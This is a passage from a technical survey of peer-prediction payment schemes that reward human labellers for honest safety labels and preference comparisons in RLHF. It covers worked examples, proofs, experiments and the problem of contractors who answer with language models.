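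These guarantees concern average pay, so they may not hold if contributors dislike risk or if the sponsor pays a bonus only for scores above a pass mark. Miller and colleagues suggest using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that contributors who want the prize will aim for the highest average score whatever their attitude to risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) sets a stricter standard for the scores, requiring that honesty give contributors at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does.

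### Correlated agreement

With more than two possible answers, the rule can reward a dishonest answer even if everyone else is honest. Suppose contributors judge 60% of responses safe, 30% borderline and 10% unsafe. When Ana judges a response unsafe, there is a 10% chance that Ben judges it safe, a 70% chance that he judges it borderline and a 20% chance that he agrees with her. Her expected score for an answer is the chance that Ben gives the same answer minus the share of all responses that get that answer. She can therefore expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for saying "unsafe" and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for saying "borderline".

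Shnayder and colleagues show that the original rule works when one contributor's judgement of an item makes a peer less likely to give each of the other possible judgements. This condition may hold for unrelated categories, such as cats and dogs, but it often fails for scales. They found that it did not hold for the grades students gave one another on a large online course platform.

Their solution, correlated agreement, also gives credit for answers that tend to occur together. For each pair of answers i and j, the sponsor needs to know whether this quantity is positive:

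$$\Delta_{ij} = P(\text{Ana judges } i,\ \text{Ben judges } j) - P(\text{Ana judges } i)\,P(\text{Ben judges } j)$$

If it is positive, the two answers count as a match. The sponsor then subtracts matches across different items from matches on the same item, as before. In the example, "borderline" and "unsafe" match themselves and each other, while "safe" matches only itself. If Ana judges a response unsafe, that answer now earns her 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Saying "borderline" also earns 0.5, and saying "safe" earns −0.5.

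Softening her answer now neither raises nor lowers Ana's score. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategy scores higher than honesty and that honesty scores strictly higher than reporting without looking. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that an honest answer scores strictly higher than every other answer only if each possible answer has a different set of matches. A sponsor that cares about the difference between "borderline" and "unsafe" would need another way to reward people for distinguishing them carefully.

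The sponsor only has to know which answers are positively correlated, not how strongly. If it doesn't know, it can estimate this from a large number of reports, and the guarantee then holds approximately.

### Scores as shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck's work offers a more general explanation of why these scores favour honesty. They treat the score as a measure of mutual information, meaning how much one person's reports reveal about another's. Under correlated agreement, the average score of honest contributors is

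$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \left| \Delta_{ij} \right|$$

This is zero if the two people's judgements are unrelated and grows as they become more closely related. In the two-answer example, each of the four entries has a size of 0.0324, which gives the same average of 0.065.

Ana doesn't know what Ben saw, so she can base her report only on her own signal. She can change some labels, merge categories or randomize her answers, but none of this can make her report more informative about Ben's judgement than her signal was. This result is called the data processing inequality. For example, if Ana reverses a random tenth of her labels, her average score falls from 0.065 to 0.052.

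Other measures of shared information have the same property, so a sponsor can base payments on them too. According to the *Aggregation* chapter, some of these schemes make honesty a contributor's best choice whatever the others do. This helps less when looking takes effort. If Ben always says "safe", his reports contain no information, so Ana earns 0 whether she looks or not and has no incentive to make the effort.

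The chapter also warns that the sponsor needs enough data to estimate how reports are related, and that complicated payments may confuse contributors. It suggests that checking agreement between labellers or using known-answer questions is often more practical for RLHF. Agreement can be a useful diagnostic, but paying contributors for it would again give them an incentive to call everything safe.

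### Other equilibria and mixed batches

Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that every method that asks only for reports has at least one uninformative equilibrium. They also cite an older result that when two people answer a single question with two possible answers, some uninformative equilibrium must pay more than honesty. Under the forecasting method above, contributors who all say "safe" earn 95 cents per item, while honest ones average 81 cents. Participants in one experiment soon found equilibria of this kind.

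*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium for questions with two answers by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the payments. The sponsor still has to know the underlying probabilities, and one answer has to be more common than the other.

Subtracting agreement across items makes uninformative reporting less attractive, but Ana still has no reason to look if everyone else reports that way. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that Ana's peer always reports honestly. But if that chance is small, the payments have to be large. If only one peer in ten always reports honestly and the rest always say "safe", Ana's average reward for looking falls to a tenth of what it was,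 so the sponsor would have to pay nearly $40 per point instead of $4.

The scores also can't detect a consistent relabelling. If every contributor swaps "safe" and "unsafe", their reports are still just as closely related, so everyone earns the same as for telling the truth. This is probably a minor problem for safety labels, because contributors would have to coordinate for no extra money, and a few questions with known answers would expose them.

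A more serious limitation is that, before anyone looks at the items, each must be as likely as any other to receive a given judgement. Suppose half of the responses are about weapons and half about cooking, and that 18% of the first group and 2% of the second are unsafe. The overall rate is still 10%, and honest contributors still average 0.065. But if Ana and Ben don't judge the responses and simply label everything about weapons "unsafe" and everything about cooking "safe", they agree on every shared item and on only half of the unrelated pairs. Each of them then scores 0.5, nearly eight times the honest average.

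The order of the items can cause the same problem. If everyone sees the items in the same order, contributors could agree to label every odd-numbered item "unsafe". Kong, Ma and Wu therefore assume that each person gets a separately shuffled list.

To discourage labelling by topic, the sponsor can compare weapons responses only with other weapons responses, and cooking responses only with other cooking responses. That strategy then earns 0, while honest work still averages 0.06. But the sponsor can only separate items by features it has thought of, and contributors could coordinate on others, such as response length.

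## Peer prediction for preference pairs

Subtracting agreement across items only works if knowing the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Preference pairs from different prompts can meet this condition if the sponsor shuffles which response comes first, but pairs that share a response can't. For example, given responses A, B and C to the same prompt, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

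Comparisons that share a response are correlated. If all six orders of the three responses are equally likely and nobody makes mistakes, a person who prefers A to B has a 2/3 chance of preferring A to C. If the sponsor used A against C as the "unrelated" item in the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, an honest label on A against B would earn 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, instead of the usual 1/2. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases its reward on this correlation.

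### Strong stochastic transitivity

Their method assumes strong stochastic transitivity. In words, if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority for A over C is larger than either of those majorities. In symbols, if P(A beats B) and P(B beats C) are both above ½, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } C) > \max\{P(A \text{ beats } B),\ P(B \text{ beats } C)\}$$

For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, more than 70% must prefer A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the figure would be 78%.

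Several other standard models satisfy the condition. In the Thurstone model, each person perceives a response's quality with a normally distributed error. In the Mallows model, the probability of a person's ranking falls exponentially with the number of pairs it orders differently from a reference ranking.

Chen and colleagues also need to assume that contributors have no reason to expect one response to be better than another before reading them. The contributors must also be interchangeable, meaning that the chance of preferring response A to response B doesn't depend on who is comparing them.

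### The bonus-penalty rule

The rule needs three responses to the same prompt and three contributors, each of whom compares one pair:

1. Ana compares A with B. Her report is +1 if she chooses A and −1 if she chooses B.
2. Ben compares C with B and reports +1 if he chooses C.
3. Carla compares C with A and reports +1 if she chooses C.
4. The sponsor pays Ana

$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Carla}}$$

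Ana therefore gains when her report matches Ben's and loses when it matches Carla's. If she prefers A to B, then A is probably strong and B is probably weak, so she should expect C to beat B and lose to A. In that case, her report would match Ben's and differ from Carla's.

Suppose nobody makes mistakes and A really is better than B. C is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three:

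| True order, best first | Ben's report | Carla's report | Ana's pay for choosing A | Ana's pay for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| A, B, C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

C beats B with probability 2/3 and beats A with probability 1/3. On average, Ana earns 2/3 if she tells the truth and loses 2/3 if she lies. If all three contributors always choose the first response, each product is 1 and Ana earns 0. She also averages 0 if they all choose at random.

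The rule amounts to a fine for creating a cycle. Ana loses 2 when the three reports together imply that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. She gains 2 when the opposite answer would have created a cycle, and otherwise earns nothing. To avoid negative payments, the sponsor has to add 2 to each one. (Chen and colleagues suggest adding 1, which isn't enough at this scale.)

Mistakes reduce the reward quickly. If contributors put any two responses in the right order 80% of the time, the average product of two reports shrinks to (0.8 − 0.2)² = 36% of what it would be without mistakes, and honest work earns 0.24 points per comparison. Chen and colleagues' model omits the cost of effort, but it is easy to add. If looking costs Ana 25 cents per comparison, the sponsor has to pay at least $1.04 per point. Over 100 comparisons on different prompts, she would earn $25 on average, with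 a standard deviation of about $14. If contributors were right only 60% of the time, the sponsor would have to pay more than $9 per point.

### Why honesty pays

The proof starts with a single prompt. Let Q(X, Y) be the share of people who prefer X to Y minus the share who prefer Y to X. If A is better than B, then Q(C, B) is always greater than Q(C, A):

- If C is between them, C beats B and loses to A, so the first number is positive and the second is negative.
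- If C is the best, it beats both, but strong stochastic transitivity makes its majority over B the larger one.
- If C is the worst, it loses to both, but it loses to A by more.

If B is better than A, the inequality reverses. Averaging over all the qualities the responses might have, Chen and colleagues show that Ben is more likely than Carla to match Ana, whichever answer she prefers:

$$P(s_{\text{Ben}} = s \mid s_{\text{Ana}} = s) > P(s_{\text{Carla}} = s \mid s_{\text{Ana}} = s) \quad \text{for } s = +1 \text{ and } s = -1$$

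They call this property uniform dominance. If the gap between the two probabilities is δ, Ana expects 2δ for the truth and −2δ for a lie. In the example with 80% accuracy, Ben matches her 56% of the time and Carla 44%, so δ is 0.12 and Ana expects the 0.24 above.

The theorem applies when there are at least three responses and three contributors and the sponsor has assigned the necessary pairs. Under the assumptions above, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and anyone who deviates alone earns strictly less. Honest reporting also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same because reversal leaves all the products unchanged. Equilibria in which people use different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues expect them to be rare because they require complicated coordination.

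Chen and colleagues also prove that this is the only payment rule that makes honesty strictly best in every case of uniform dominance, apart from versions that rescale it or add an amount that doesn't depend on Ana's own report. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule is a special case in which Ben supplies both reports.

Ordinary transitivity is not enough. Suppose people choose the better of two neighbours in the ranking 90% of the time, but choose the best over the worst only 60% of the time. This could happen if neighbouring responses were similar enough to compare easily but the best and worst were not. If Ana is honest, Ben matches her 44.7% of the time and Carla matches her 55.3% of the time, so Ana loses 0.21 per comparison on average. The example with 80% accuracy for every pair also fails the strict definition, because the majority for A over C is no larger than the other two, but uniform dominance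 and the result still hold.

The theorem also assumes that Ana bases her report only on her own preference. If everyone instead chooses the longer response, their reports fit a single ranking perfectly and they earn 2/3 on average, nearly three times what honest contributors earn at 80% accuracy. Shuffling the responses doesn't prevent this.

### The cost in extra comparisons

The methods in the previous section require several people to label the same item. Here, each pair needs only one label, but it must belong to a triangle of comparisons. A sponsor that collects only two responses per prompt would have to generate a third and pay to have it compared with the other two.

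Chen and colleagues show how to turn any list of pairs into a suitable one that is at most six times as long. For each pair, the sponsor adds a third response and lists all three resulting pairs in both orders. Three comparisons would be enough if the sponsor shuffled the order of responses within each pair separately for each contributor. The sponsor could then reverse the sign of a report where the formula required it, without rewarding people who always choose the first response.

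The extra comparisons are also usable training data. But with a fixed budget, the sponsor gets less variety of prompts because it collects three or more labels for each one.

### Tests on sushi rankings and music listeners

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Their main test used 249 women who were similar to each other, to fit the theory better. The women were aged 30 to 49, had mostly lived in the same part of Japan until they were 15, and had taken more than five minutes over the ranking. For each woman, the researchers drew three kinds of sushi and two peers 100 times, read the three comparisons off the rankings each time, and averaged her pay.

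The women earned 0.137 on average, and 76.3% of them earned more than zero. When the researchers replaced all the comparisons with coin flips, only about half did. A woman also tended to earn less when they replaced only her own answers with coin flips.

The selection made little difference. Across all 5,000 people, average pay was 0.138, and 78.5% had positive pay. In five other groups, the average ranged from 0.105 for 23 women from Hokuriku to 0.175 for 146 women and girls aged 5 to 29. The rule also worked despite some violations of its main assumption. Among the 249 women, the majority preferences were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but strongly transitive for only 69% of the sets.

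Almost a quarter of the women earned nothing or less for what were presumably sincere answers. Some of this was luck. With 100 draws, a person's average has a standard error of about 0.14, so roughly one in six would have earned nothing or less even if they all had the same expected pay. The rest probably had unusual tastes. Since the respondents never faced these payments, the test shows how the rule scores sincere answers but not whether it makes people answer sincerely.

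The researchers' second test applied uniform dominance to friendships rather than comparisons, using 1,892 members of the music site Last.fm. Each member reports whether they listen to an artist, gains by agreeing with a friend and loses by agreeing with a stranger. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% of members listened to, average pay was 0.37 and 76% received positive pay. For the Beatles, the figures were 0.137 and 68.5%. Random reports earned close to zero on average. The results support the general idea that agreement is informative when one peer is more likely than another to share a contributor's view, but they provide little evidence about preference pairs.

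### Paying for agreement between rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a simpler rule for contributors who rank several responses. A contributor gains a point for each pair that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they order differently. If Ana ranks A, B, C and Ben ranks A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

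This is essentially the one-dollar rule, which failed for safety labels because one answer was much more common than the other. When a pair of responses is shown in random order, neither answer is more common beforehand, and Ana's own preference is her best guess at Ben's.

The proof requires that, for any two responses, a contributor be more likely to give judgements that put them in the true order than the same judgements with those two responses swapped. The Thurstone and Mallows models meet this condition. Contributors can differ in accuracy, which the 2024 rule doesn't allow.

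The rule also meets the stricter standard set in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. As long as the others are honest, honesty therefore remains Ana's best choice, even if she dislikes risk or the sponsor pays a bonus for scores above a pass mark.

However, contributors get the maximum score if they all submit the same fixed ranking, whereas the bonus-penalty rule would pay them nothing for always choosing the first response. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each contributor, so that people have no common labels to coordinate on. They acknowledge that this doesn't help when contributors can coordinate on something visible in the responses, as when reviewers rank papers by the authors' institutions.

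They tested this rule on the sushi data too, drawing 25 rankings at a time. Real rankings mostly earned more than random ones, although not at every point in the distribution. When the researchers scrambled one person's ranking step by step, that person's average pay fell. In simulations with many items, pay also depended more on a contributor's accuracy, relative to luck, than under the bonus-penalty rule.

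### Acyclic Peer Agreement

Neither rule comes with a full account of effort. In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, proposed a model in which contributors choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly, under the same assumptions that developers use to train reward models. They set three requirements for a payment scheme:

- *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility* presumably means that contributors can't settle on reports that ignore the responses.
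- *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility* is a version of the requirement for a truthful equilibrium.
- *Effort Competitiveness* concerns whether working harder pays.

Manyika and colleagues left their proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, unfinished. They wrote that they "hope to prove" that it can satisfy all three requirements, and no proof seems to have appeared since. The first requirement may be the hardest to meet, because methods that use only reports always have an uninformative equilibrium. The requirement must therefore either mean something weaker or rely on other information.

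### When honest contributors disagree

All these guarantees assume that disagreement is noise around one shared ranking. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judging the quality of language model responses, but not for political opinions. In their example, some phone buyers want the newest technology while others want stability and a low price. A buyer in the first group whose two peers are both in the second may earn more by misreporting.

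Suppose 70% of contributors share one ranking of the responses to a political prompt and 30% hold the opposite ranking. Everyone judges pairs according to their own group's ranking with 80% accuracy, and the sponsor draws peers at random. Under the bonus-penalty rule, honest members of the majority earn 0.096 per comparison on average, while honest members of the minority lose 0.096. A minority member could earn 0 by guessing, or 0.096 by reporting the opposite of what she thinks. Honest members of smaller minorities lose more, with the loss reaching 0.19 when the minority is 10% of contributors.

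If the whole minority switches, everyone earns 0.24, and anyone who goes back to honesty loses 0.24. The switch also raises the share of labels for a response that the majority ranks higher from 62% under honest reporting to 80%. The reward model would then learn a score gap of 1.39 instead of 0.49, and the sponsor would see a consensus that doesn't exist. Paying for agreement between rankings causes the same problem, because it also assumes a single underlying order.

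The damage depends on whether people know they are in the minority. If Ana knows only that opinion splits 70 to 30, her own preference suggests she is probably in the majority, and honesty still earns her 0.04 on average. If she is actually in the minority, she wouldn't learn this quickly from her pay, because she would need roughly 850 comparisons to distinguish losses of 0.096 from bad luck. But on a political prompt, she may already know that most other contributors disagree with her.

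Opposed groups may be less of a problem on ordinary prompts, but disagreement there isn't just noise either. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, attributes most disagreements in the preference datasets it examined to causes such as vague prompts and differing tastes in style. These differences needn't divide people into two opposed groups. If the minority shares the majority's ranking on four prompts out of five and opposes it on the fifth, honest minority members still average 0.17 per comparison, against 0.21 for the majority, but on every contested prompt they would earn more by lying.

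A sponsor that knows which contributors share views could score each one only against like-minded peers. Honest minority members would then earn as much as anyone else. But if contributors chose their own groups, they could pick the easiest one to match. If the sponsor instead inferred the groups from past labels, contributors could change their labels to get into a better-paid group. Small groups might also have too few members to cover the necessary triangles. A simpler option is to pay a flat rate on contested prompts, which removes the reason to lie but also the reward for reading carefully.

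## Whether peer prediction works with real people

Researchers have to pay people under a payment rule to find out whether it changes what they report, which the sushi tests did not do. Few studies have done this, and their results are mixed.

### The Halloween game

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues reported the first controlled online experiment on how people behave under peer prediction. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and told them a story in which some children visit a house on Halloween and each secretly receives one sweet. Half of all houses give out M&M's 20% of the time, the other half give them out 70% of the time, and both kinds give out gummy bears otherwise. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays them based on what they all claim.

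In the basic version, three players stayed together for 20 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's past claims. Everyone got $1 for taking part, plus their average reward per round:

| Player's claim | A peer claims M&M's | A peer claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If everyone is honest, each player averages 91 cents and would earn less by being the only one to lie. But if they all claim M&M's every time, they each get $1.50.

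The share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's, whatever sweet they had, rose from 8% to about 46% over the game. About 15% of players were honest throughout, and at most 5% of groups ended up with everyone honest. By comparison, two-thirds of the 411 people who played alone for a flat 90 cents a round were honest throughout.

Gao and colleagues also tried to make the dishonest equilibria less attractive. When they paid the same for agreeing on either sweet, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. They then used groups of four and scored each player against the other three. Under one rule, unanimous claims paid only 15 cents, while honesty paid 50 cents on average. Fewer than 2% of the groups became unanimous, but none became fully honest, and only 16% of players were honest throughout. Under another four-player rule, more than half the players made nearly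 random claims, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

### What the game leaves out

Players knew which sweet they had without any effort, so the main weakness of flat pay, that it gives people no reason to look carefully, couldn't show up. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do better when honest answers take more work than strategic ones.

The game also made coordination easy. Players could see every possible payment, kept the same partners and got feedback after each round. A sponsor can make coordination harder by drawing a new peer for every item and reporting earnings less often. The players on flat pay also played alone, so the groups differed in whether they had partners as well as in how they were paid.

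The instructions told players that they could claim either sweet. Kong and colleagues object that a real sponsor would encourage people to be honest. There is some evidence that wording matters. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 159 people, in which pairs of workers reported whether they were beginners or experts. Both workers did at least as well by always claiming to be experts as by telling the truth, at the expense of a third player. Some had to type "I am an expert" to make this claim, while others typed a neutral label such as "Option B". The explicit wording made play more truthful. The experiment shared the problem of a dishonest equilibrium that paid contributors better, though it wasn't a peer-prediction game.

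Several later rules, including the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule and Kong and colleagues' adjusted payments, remove the advantage of everyone making the same claim. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, honest players would average 0.125 points per round and players who always claimed M&M's would get 0. But the four-player games give reason to doubt that removing this advantage would be enough to make people honest.

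### Telling people that honesty pays

Researchers testing the Bayesian truth serum usually don't explain its scoring to participants. Instead, they tell them that an algorithm can detect honest answers and that the highest scorers will get a bonus. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It tests whether people believe the message. The message may not be true, because honesty maximises a participant's average score only if the others are honest and the theory's other assumptions hold.

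The truth-serum message often works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann reviews, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. With the message, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the message reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

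In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Pickard, Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. According to Lehmann, a message to participants reduced exaggeration, but also showing them their scores added little. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the truth serum made no difference to how people answered ordinary questions about health and well-being. It did, however, make people less likely to keep a preselected answer on the well-being questions.

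*Does Truth Pay* (Neville and Williams, 2025), a more recent test, randomly assigned 877 people on Prolific to the truth serum, the truth serum with part of the bonus paid halfway through, or ordinary pay. The researchers had registered a prediction that the truth serum would make people more willing to agree with socially undesirable statements, but people in the truth-serum groups agreed with them less. Paying part of the bonus early didn't significantly help. Agreement is an indirect measure of honesty, because nobody knows how many participants really held those views. Still, this was the second preregistered study to cast doubt on the method.

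There is less evidence on the effect of the scores themselves. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no message about honesty but saw their score after each question. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so the feedback may have taught them to answer more accurately.

### Experiments in which looking takes effort

The experiment most relevant to a sponsor tested peer betting, in which participants bet on what others will answer. As Lehmann describes it, participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before guessing, they could do an extra, unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box. The researchers explained the payments in full but did not suggest that honesty was the best strategy.

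People who bet on their peers did significantly more of these tasks than people on flat pay, though fewer than people paid for choosing the right box. The extra effort made their guesses more accurate, a benefit the Halloween game couldn't detect. But a closely related method, the Bayesian market, made no difference to honesty in a separate study.

There is less evidence on rules that use several items. The peer truth serum pays contributors for matching a peer's answer, and pays more when that answer is rare. Lehmann reports that it slightly but significantly improved data quality in two studies, one of students grading each other's work and the other of online workers answering questions about themselves. It isn't clear whether the participants understood the rule.

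Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several rules on three million grades that students on the edX course platform had given each other. Such simulations can measure how much scores vary by luck, but like the sushi tests, they can't show whether the payments would change what people report. Lehmann makes this objection to many tests of this kind.

Karger and colleagues got encouraging results from 1,284 people on Prolific, who each made ten forecasts. Some were paid for coming close to the predictions of forecasters with excellent records. This group was significantly more accurate than people on flat pay, and about as accurate as people paid according to what happened. But Lehmann notes that participants may have seen the expert forecasts as close to the truth. If so, the experiment is better evidence for scoring contributors against a trusted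 evaluator than against each other.

### Occasional checks by a trusted evaluator

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that if a sponsor has trusted evaluators, adding peer prediction usually makes things worse. Their argument starts with signals that contributors can easily observe without judging an essay's quality, such as its length or number of spelling mistakes.

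A rule that requires no prior knowledge of how contributors' judgements are related can't distinguish careful judgements from other information that contributors share. If an easily observed signal is at least as closely related across contributors as their careful judgements are, they can earn at least as much by reporting it, with less effort. Labelling every response about weapons "unsafe" was an example. Gao and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are situations in which all contributors would be better off reporting an easily observed signal than telling the truth.

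They then compare two ways of using a trusted evaluator, who checks each label with probability p. Both schemes pay the contributor for a checked label based on how that label compares with the evaluator's. For unchecked labels, one scheme pays a peer-prediction score and the other pays a flat amount.

With flat pay, Ana will look if

$$p\,\bigl(R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{cheap}}\bigr) \geq c$$

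where the two R's are her average rewards, when checked, for an honest label and for the best label she could give without looking, and c is the cost of looking. Ben's reports don't appear in the formula, so if it holds, Ana should be honest whatever he does.

In the earlier safety-label example, contributors are right 80% of the time and looking costs them 25 cents. If the evaluator is equally accurate and the sponsor uses the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule to compare Ana with the evaluator, at $40 per point, an honest label earns an average of $2.59 when checked, while a label based on an irrelevant feature earns an average of zero. Checking about 10% of labels is therefore enough to cover the cost of looking.

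Suppose the sponsor also pays $4 per point for Ana's score against Ben on unchecked labels. If everyone labels by the same irrelevant feature, which applies to half the responses, each person earns $2 per unchecked label. The sponsor would have to check 46% of labels before everyone would earn more by all labeling honestly, and 49% before Ana would stop using the feature while the others kept using it.

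Gao and colleagues prove that flat pay needs no more checking than any peer prediction rule they knew of, with a technical condition for rules that require contributors to make predictions too. The proof assumes that contributors care only about their average reward, use the same strategy on every item, and can all see the same irrelevant signal without effort.

It also assumes that rewards cost the sponsor nothing, because the researchers had school grades and online badges in mind. A sponsor paying money could check fewer labels by offering more per check, but contributors would face more risk. In the example, Ana could already gain or lose $40 on one check.

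The comparison also sets a high standard for peer prediction, because honesty has to earn everyone at least as much as any other equilibrium would. A sponsor that only needs honesty to be one of the equilibria doesn't need checks. Whether this weaker requirement is enough depends on how likely contributors are to coordinate on another equilibrium, which they may be able to do without communicating by using an obvious feature such as response length.

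A layered scheme could reduce the number of trusted evaluations needed. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal in which evaluators check one group of students, those students serve as peers for a second group, and so on. Each group has a reason to be honest because the group above it does, but everyone has to know which group they are in.

### When nobody has the answer

The trusted evaluator can make mistakes but must be unbiased, and careful judgements must predict the evaluator's answer better than signals that take little effort to notice. An expert can meet these conditions when checking a dosing calculation. When preference pairs depend on taste, expert review is a weak check and can encourage misreporting. If Ana knows that the expert likes short answers, the checks reward her for choosing the shorter response even when she prefers the longer one.

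In such cases, the alternative to peer prediction is to pay a flat rate and ask people what they think. Lehmann argues that a new method should have to outperform flat pay, since people often answer well without special incentives. Lehmann adds that a complicated payment rule may confuse people or give them a reason to collude. Peer prediction is most promising when the judgement takes real effort and contributors have no strong reason to lie, as in the peer-betting experiment. For a quick judgement of tone, flat pay may work just as well.

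### Bonuses and cautious contributors

The guarantees for honesty cover only average pay, so workers may lie to avoid the risk of a low score. Suppose Ana labels 100 items under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, and the sponsor dismisses anyone who scores below zero. She has roughly a one in twenty chance of losing her job through bad luck if she is honest, but she can keep it for certain by calling everything safe, which always scores zero. Even without the threat of dismissal, cautious workers might call everything safe to avoid any risk to their pay.

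Bonuses for top scorers can have the opposite effect and encourage people to gamble. In the safety example, the peer truth serum would give 3.85 points for a match on "unsafe" and 1.35 for a match on "safe". Honest labels earn 1.17 points on average, compared with 1 point for always saying "unsafe". But on any one item, an honest contributor has a 10% chance of the 3.85-point reward, while someone who always says "unsafe" has a 26% chance.

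Researchers often pay bonuses to the participants with the highest scores. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), for example, describes a survey that gave $5 to the top 10% of participants by truth-serum score. Lehmann warns that such prizes distort the incentives the scores are supposed to create.

The stricter standard from *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* addresses both problems. For every possible score t, it requires that

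$$P(\text{honest score} \geq t) \geq P(\text{dishonest score} \geq t)$$

The standard therefore covers gamblers as well as cautious contributors.

Miller and colleagues' prize lottery makes any truthful rule with a limited range of scores meet this standard, but a single lottery loses most of the information in a long batch. If the original score is the share of 100 items on which two people agree, converting it into a chance of winning makes the difference between careful and careless work ten times smaller relative to the random variation in the result.

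A better version divides the items into separate groups and holds a lottery for each. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule needs two items for each score, so 100 items allow 50 lotteries. In the safety example, an honest contributor wins 26.6 of them on average and a guesser wins 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The honest contributor's lead is less than half a standard deviation, compared with about one and a half under the original rule.

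### Enforced agreement

For questions with two possible answers, the same paper proposes a rule that avoids lotteries. The sponsor decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a contributor's batch. If the contributor gives one answer too often, the sponsor switches randomly chosen labels to the other answer before scoring. The sponsor then pays the contributor simply for agreeing with a peer.

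Suppose the sponsor sets the quota at 26 "unsafe" and 74 "safe" labels, and Ana judges 20 of her 100 responses unsafe. The sponsor switches six of her "safe" labels to "unsafe" if she is honest, and 26 if she labels everything safe.

| Ana's strategy | Expected matches without a quota | Expected matches with the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 67 |
| Always "safe" | 75 | 62 |

The quota removes the advantage of overusing the common answer. Since it fixes the final number of each label, lying can only put more labels on the wrong items. Each misplaced label is less likely to match Ben's, which reduces Ana's chance of reaching any given score. The proof assumes only that Ben is more likely to give an answer when Ana has judged the item that way than when she hasn't. The quota doesn't have to match the true proportions.

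In simulations based on real labels, enforced agreement distinguished effort from luck better than the other rules that met the standard, except when the two answers were almost equally common. In another simulation, 50 contributors each labelled 50 items and received a bonus if they scored above a threshold. Enforced agreement achieved a target level of effort at the lowest cost, and its advantage grew as the target rose.

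This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that linear pay gets closer to the ideal than a bonus. The results probably differ because the simulated contributors didn't mind risk and the sponsor couldn't pay anyone a negative amount.

The rule penalizes some honest contributors. Someone whose batch happens to contain few unsafe responses loses matches when the sponsor switches correct labels. The sponsor can still train on the original labels, but it may have trouble explaining the deductions. With three or more possible answers, the rule no longer protects cautious contributors, and even the guarantee about average scores holds only if the sponsor knows or estimates how the answers are related.

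A quota also doesn't prevent contributors from coordinating on signals that take little effort to observe, such as length. If they all label the 26 longest responses "unsafe", they meet the quota exactly and agree on all 100 items.

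## Contributors who answer with a language model

Contributors who want to coordinate without reading the items can use a language model, which works better than labelling by length or topic. It gives them a plausible answer to every item within seconds, and other contributors can get much the same answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call this a cheap signal in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

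Several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI, as Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. An internal document also barred reviewers of contractors' work from using AI, including Grammarly and AI translation.

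The reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and work finished very quickly. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions, because explanations could help contractors hide their AI use. It also bans AI detectors as unreliable. Repetitive words and em dashes appear only in written work. A contractor who asks a model which of two responses is better and then clicks on the model's choice leaves no clue except speed, and can avoid that by waiting a minute.

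The scale of the problem is unclear. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", and some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people. The evidence comes from a few anonymous workers, and Cox gives no figure for how many people the companies dismissed or failed to catch.

### How common it is

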